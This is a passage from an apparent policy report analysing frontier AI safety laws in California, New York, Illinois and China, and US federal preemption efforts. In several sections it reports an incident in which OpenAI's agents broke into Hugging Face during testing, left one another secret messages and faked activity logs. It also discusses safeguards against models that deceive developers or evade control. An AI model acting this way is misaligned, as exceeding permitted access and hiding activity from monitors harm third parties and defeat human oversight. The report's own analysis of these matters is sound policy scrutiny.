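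Newsom then convened a working group, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law, and as a weaker sequel to SB 1047. A July 2025 draft included yearly audits from 2030. California Assembly analysts noted that the draft required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to keep that ability. The law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 does not include the audits or the shutdown disclosure. Large developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any.

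### What developers must do

The act, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without being subject to most of these duties.

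The act's duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes dangers from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activities of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

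A large developer's framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents, among other subjects. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. As a California Assembly analysis pointed out, the act sets no particular standards for what companies disclose on these subjects.

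A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report can be part of a model card. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how outsiders were involved. This rule would have barred Google from waiting three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless it could show that it had released the experimental version mainly so that others could evaluate it.

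Developers explain in their own frameworks when they consider a model substantially modified, which leaves room for argument. On 12 February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a test of reasoning puzzles. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Google relied on its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro and said that more tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model, in which case people used that model for a week before Google published its card.

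Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which applies much less to models that a company keeps to itself. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to OES, in confidence, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

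The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints and tell the employee each month what they have done in response.

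These protections do not cover disclosures to outside evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Even if they are right, they would probably need another law to protect them.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. A court can therefore compare what the company promised with what it did. It does not have to decide how much testing is enough, which a court might have to do under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

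California can enforce a company's promise only if it is specific, which gives companies a reason to be vague. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If that is right, Anthropic's pause pledge was never in the document that California could enforce, and dropping it in February 2026 had no consequences under SB 53. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the group behind the complaint against OpenAI, but criticizes Anthropic too, even though Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

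A developer may also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change should not excuse anything the developer did while the old version applied.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption doesn't cover breaking the framework itself, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework could still owe a penalty.

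Only large developers can be fined, by up to $1 million per violation depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not risk a fine under it. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said that the company's annualised revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so the maximum penalty equals at most about 26 minutes of its revenue. For a company that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million a year, it equals about 17 and a half hours.

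The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the act does not specify. A model that runs for 90 days without a required safeguard might be one violation or 90. Even if each day counted separately, the maximum of $90 million would be less than two days of OpenAI's revenue at its 2025 rate.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could help someone do serious damage through hacking.

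The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes them as "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". They are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides what it can do or otherwise works against their intentions.

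OpenAI had anticipated the objection in *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report it published with the model. In a note there, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it "could give the impression" that any internal use of a model with High cyber capability requires the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

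OpenAI's interpretation matters a lot because the company concedes in the same report that its monitoring of internal use would not meet the standard for these safeguards. The system reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened, so it could not prevent harm.

The evidence about the model's autonomy is mixed. It solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios in one outside test. But in OpenAI's own simulated attacks on computer networks, its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the lack of a clear demonstration of autonomy as enough reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious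 about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied even on its own interpretation.

Critics also reject the claim that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. They seem to have the better argument. Outsiders can judge compliance only by the framework OpenAI published, and OpenAI admits that its text could be read as the critics read it. If a company could settle such a dispute by explaining later what it had meant, the duty to follow a published framework would achieve little.

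OpenAI could have avoided the problem by changing the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it when they need to.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released, so OpenAI's interpretation prevailed in practice while people used the model.

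The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Fortune reports that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. The incident makes the concern about internal use much less hypothetical than it was in February, though it does not prove that the safeguards would have prevented the attack.

### Why Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold

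Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August 2026. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, agreed that the OpenAI incident did not meet the SB 53 threshold. He said the state knew about this and similar incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

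Under the act, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

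The agents hacked computers, but there is no report that they injured anyone, so the provisions on weights and loss of control do not apply. The definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks like theirs, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

The provision on deception is harder to dismiss. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The act exempts deception during evaluations designed to elicit it, but the agents were taking a hacking test, so the exemption probably does not apply. The deception must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act does not explain. OES could argue that it did not, because the agents were mainly seeking information about their test. But hundreds of agents joined in attacking another company,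 and a similar attack on a hospital or power grid could kill people. On the published facts, OpenAI arguably had a duty to report.

It is unclear whether anyone at the hearing considered this. METR published its findings 16 days later. The briefing for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), says the duty covers death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out deception. OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident was reportable.

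Snow's answer was testimony, not a formal ruling. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who has opened his own investigation, decides whether to sue. Even if OpenAI had nothing to report, it may still have broken its framework, which would be a separate violation.

The state would probably have learned little from a report after the attack. Such a report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, and OpenAI announced the attack publicly long before the 15-day deadline. An earlier warning would have been more useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, two months before its agents reached Hugging Face, but SB 53 imposes no general duty to report near misses.

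Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She thought the law left "gaping holes", because a serious cyberattack might not do $1 billion in damage. When she asked whether OES had received any reports through its new online portal, Snow said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but gave no number. He said OES had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the attacks and was still evaluating the thresholds. Bauer-Kahan concluded that the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably help the state more than anything it would get under SB 53.

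Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, asked whether the compute threshold should be lower now that less capable models can also do dangerous things. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents with such models but does not require it.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it had several ways to trigger the state's involvement. He wrote the bill and made AI safety part of his 2026 campaign for Congress, so he has an interest in this view. Calvin claims only that the state could by now have been developing mandatory audits and duties to prevent loss of control. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environments were poorly sealed, though a yearly visit could also have missed it. Newsom's office responds that he signed SB 53, which was "designed to be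 updated". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna prefers federal regulation.

### Attempts to strengthen the law

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now supports a stricter law. The change followed an attack that SB 53 had not required the company to disclose. OpenAI had fought hardest against SB 1047. Its support may make amendments easier to pass, but stricter reporting is also a small burden for a company that has already disclosed its worst incident and would like competitors to do the same.

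Newsom announced an AI cyber-defence programme on the day of the hearing. It is part of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, within OES, and focuses on finding vulnerabilities, strengthening networks and responding to incidents. It could limit the damage from an attack by a criminal or an escaped AI agent. As witnesses described it, the programme helps defenders but does not add to developers' duties.

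Two bills dealt with the lack of standards and auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses Senator Jerry McNerney's bill proposing a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The Senate had passed the bill 31 to 7 before the committee considered it on 1 July. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

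Both subjects matter because auditors without standards could check only whether a company had kept its own promises. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass such an audit because it wrote its compliance framework to be easy to follow. He suggests borrowing from financial accounting, where companies do not write the rules they are audited against. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball takes the opposite view, that SB 53 benefits from prescribing so little because the technology changes too fast for officials to set good technical standards. An expert commission might partly reconcile the two views if it could revise its standards faster than the legislature can amend a law.

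### Evidence before penalties

Defenders of SB 53 say that punishment was never its main purpose. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents it as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence needed for later regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November with Scott Singer as lead writer, develops the same defence. Policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while the government checks their claims.

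The complaint against OpenAI offers some support for this view. The Midas Project based it on OpenAI's own safety report, the kind of document the law requires. But OpenAI published such reports before SB 53 existed, so the law is not the only reason this evidence was available.

The act lets OES review what companies send, but gives it no power to inspect them or demand more documents. The attorney general can investigate under other laws, as Bonta is doing, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement with them.

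The Carnegie report also describes the law as only a first step. It says California should strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It adds that early decisions, such as which companies the rules cover and how detailed frameworks must be, will shape the system for years. Michael Chen, who wrote the report with Ziosi and others, has since joined OES, where he may be able to act on this advice. Another co-author now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, works at OpenAI.

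The first official reports are due from January 2027, when OES must publish combined, anonymous information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The original documents are exempt from California's public records law, and neither report has to include companies' summaries of internal risks. If OES applies its threshold as it did to Hugging Face, its report could include very few incidents, even though several companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems during the year it covers.

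The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January whether to change how the law defines frontier models and the developers it covers. Its recommendation could address Guru's question about smaller models. The act does not require the department to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident.

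## New York, Illinois and federal attempts to override state laws

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that closely follow California's SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its main new requirement, a yearly independent audit of large developers, begins in 2028. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from making such rules, but none of their attempts had become a statute by early December 2026.

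### New York's RAISE Act

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same companies as California's law, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for most duties, $500 million in yearly revenue. The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company based in San Francisco is not exempt if its model is deployed in New York. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

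New York has set up an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its Department of Financial Services to supervise large developers. These developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, naming their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. They also share the office's running costs. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports.

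A large developer must have a current statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the act does not allow the office to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its unpaid share of the costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register. The act does not mention court orders to stop operating in New York, which would be a much greater threat than the daily penalty.

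Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. As in California, a separate 24-hour deadline applies to alerts about imminent danger.

However, New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would therefore raise the same question of whether the agents' deception was enough to require a report. DIGIT may be able to fix this by requiring reports of near misses, because the act lets it add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. A developer might object in court that this rewrites the legislature's definition.

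Under the RAISE Act, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, failing to file a required report or making a misleading statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that her office has encouraged AI employees to come forward with complaints. Unlike the laws in California and Illinois, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so these employees would have to rely on other laws.

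New York has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could give the state expertise that California's emergency office lacks, but the act does not require developers to give it access to unreleased models.

### What New York removed

The legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed on changes. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

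According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, New York's first bill would have banned a developer from releasing a model that the developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A careless company could have concluded that the risk was reasonable, but a court could have examined that judgement later. Under the final act, a court can consider only whether the company followed its own framework and told the truth about it.

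The bill also defined reportable incidents more broadly. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, and the critical failure of technical controls. These events were reportable even if they injured no one, as long as they were demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have found it very hard to argue that the Hugging Face attack fell outside that list.

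Several other provisions disappeared or shrank:

- Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a yearly independent audit, with a published report, that is absent from the final text.
- The bill covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on a frontier model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A company can now copy much of a frontier model's ability in this way and stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations.
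- Developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, and the maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to a tenth of that, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains.
- Safety reports now go to the financial services department instead of the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. DIGIT must consider passing them on, but the official who can sue has no automatic right to see them.

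The lower penalties probably matter least, because even $30 million would have been far below the $250 million needed to deter the company in the earlier example. Losing the ban and the audit is more serious, because New York is left with no rule about how much danger is too much and no requirement that anyone outside a company check its claims.

### What an Illinois auditor examines

Illinois adopted the audit requirement three months after New York dropped it. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a step from companies' own reports to independent verification.

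The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first counts as large, if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. Section 10 also requires the developer to follow its framework, so the auditor has to check whether the developer did what it promised.

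The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied". It must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff with enough authority to run them. The lead auditor signs the report.

An audit of this kind could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which no independent party was required to decide. An Illinois auditor would have had to take a position, though perhaps not until months after the release.

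The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe or whether the framework is any good, so a company can pass by keeping undemanding promises. The audit also does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in another section of the act. An auditor can check the company's procedures for recognising incidents, because the framework must describe them, but need not look for incidents that the company failed to report.

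Auditors get access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The act does not mention interviews with employees or tests of models. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may forbid them to take notes or make copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a finding that the company disputes.

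Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the type of redaction as far as it safely can. Under the act, officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. The company must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit.

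A bad audit has no automatic consequences. The company does not have to follow the recommendations or stop using a model. The act penalises companies for having no audit, but not for failing one. The attorney general could use the findings to sue the company for breaking its framework, with penalties capped at $1 million and $3 million, as in New York. Customers, investors and journalists could also read about the failure, and that publicity may well cost the company more than the penalty.

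### An auditor the company pays

The company chooses the auditor and normally pays the fee, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The act addresses the most obvious forms of this conflict by barring either side from having a financial interest in the other and banning fees that depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. The report must name everyone who worked on it and disclose any conflicts of interest.

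These rules don't address an auditor's interest in being rehired. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A critical report that makes the developer switch firms would cost the auditor $5 million, even if no payment depended on the result. This pressure is unusually strong in frontier AI because there are so few large developers, and an auditor that becomes known as strict could lose most of its market.

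The act does not define "financial interest", so it is also unclear whether selling other services to the company counts as one. A court might decide that Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic disqualifies it from auditing Anthropic in Illinois.

Federal law deals with the same problem more thoroughly in financial auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also requires lead audit partners to rotate and has a public board inspect audit firms. Illinois's AI law has none of these safeguards. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not specify which standards, or who should write them for AI.

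It would be better for the state to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Illinois already charges large developers to cover the cost of administering the act, so it could collect audit fees in the same way. The state would then need to know which auditors are competent, which is hard in such a small field. The act allows auditors to be paid but does not require it, so a nonprofit could also work for free, as Transluce does at OpenAI. But few organisations could afford to do that every year for several companies.

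Despite these weaknesses, a paid auditor is better than none. The auditor sees documents that outsiders do not, and a named person who signs a false report risks their reputation. The report will also still exist if a disaster later reveals what the auditor overlooked.

### Not yet in force

Neither law was in force by early December 2026, so neither has reached the first of the five enforcement levels. New York's portal and enforcement unit count only as preparation.

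From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will both require large developers to file disclosure statements, and each state must publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders can use these lists to check whether the states are enforcing the requirement. If a well-known company is missing from a list that spring and the state does nothing, that will be the first real evidence that a law in force is not being enforced. Incident reporting will be much harder to check because the reports are confidential. New York's first combined figures are due in January 2028 and those from Illinois a year later.

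The audits will take longest. Illinois requires companies to hire an auditor each year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first published report may not appear until 2029.

### Federal attempts without a statute

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. In 2025 supporters of pre-emption put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

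President Trump then tried something similar by executive order. In Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money in a federal broadband programme. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

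Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier safety. Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they set no precedent that the task force could use against New York or Illinois. The article mentions no case in which the administration withheld broadband money over a frontier safety law.

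A White House letter had a more direct effect on a frontier AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed the bill, which would have required public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a state House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate. Fiefia has since won a state Senate seat and plans to bring the bill back.

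In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as pre-empted where the law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. Even if the commission has that authority, its argument would be hard to apply to the RAISE Act, because there are no federal safety rules for frontier models that the act could conflict with.

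### One rulebook or several

Companies complain that they have to follow a different set of rules in each state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the result an "emerging patchwork". The frontier laws differ from one another in only a few respects, however:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
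| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor can use largely the same framework to comply with all three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model rather than a patchwork. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that the states could also share the confidential reports they receive, through a platform that financial regulators already use.

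The industry's estimate of what state AI laws cost does not apply well to the frontier laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. The figure rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, worries particularly about small businesses. However, most duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

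There is still a good case for a federal law. A catastrophe would cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence and weapons experts that no state can match. Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, agrees that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter. But the federal government has repealed its reporting order and now relies on voluntary agreements. If Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, developers would be free of most of the binding rules described here.

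### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI", and 203 state lawmakers warned in a letter that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge state laws.

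Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan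 had not released the full text.

A federal minimum would cover states that have no law, but it would do little to make the rules uniform for companies. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are stricter. Illinois requires audits but gives companies until 2028 to comply, while New York's law starts a year earlier and doesn't require audits. Both states' laws partly address this by letting a company follow a federal rule instead if state officials find it equivalent. New York allows this only for incident reports, and Illinois only if the federal rule also requires comparable audits.

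Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. They are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate, and 31 short of the 290 needed in the House to override a veto. Trump wants fewer state rules, so he has little reason to sign a bill that keeps the strictest ones.

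## China's binding content rules and its guidance on catastrophic risk

China, unlike the European Union or any American state, reviews chatbots before the public can use them. Companies must submit most public generative AI services to the internet regulator, which mainly checks whether the answers are politically and socially acceptable. By the end of April 2026 it had cleared 868 services, and campaigns in 2025 and 2026 led to action against more than 17,000 AI products. None of the published results mentions catastrophic risks, which are instead covered in national guidance that companies may legally ignore.

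### What a company files

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has built up these rules since 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, begins with rules for algorithms that recommend videos or news, followed in January 2023 by rules on synthetic voices, images and faces. The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China, and any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes nearly every general chatbot, must go through the CAC's review. Companies that only develop a model or use it internally are exempt.

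Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing", in which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. For the service filing, the company tests the model and submits a security assessment, along with its test questions, blocked keywords and instructions for the people who labelled its training data. Provincial officials then test the model with their own questions, and the central CAC makes the final decision. Although the law calls this a filing, the company must complete it before launching the service, so it works much like a licence. An app that only calls an approved model needs a simpler local registration instead.

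A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks the company must test for, including threats to the socialist system, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted questions on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

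After approval, officials can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, order the company to correct a fault, and suspend the service if it does not. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches, such as those that disable critical infrastructure. The amendments also added the law's first mention of AI, but *AI Safety in China #23*, published by Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, calls this mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. The maximum fine is only slightly larger than California's, so suspension is a much greater threat to a big company.

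China has also required services since September 2025 to mark AI-generated content with both a visible or audible label and hidden data in the file. Rules on services that imitate a human companion took effect on 15 July 2026 and include a ban on virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Shortly before that date, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents, so the companion rules changed what companies did before anyone enforced them.

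DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes that providers of synthetic media services must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or ID card. This older duty was not mainly meant to prevent dangerous misuse, but it could help, since police could use the records to trace someone who asked a model for help with a weapon.

### What the regulator has enforced

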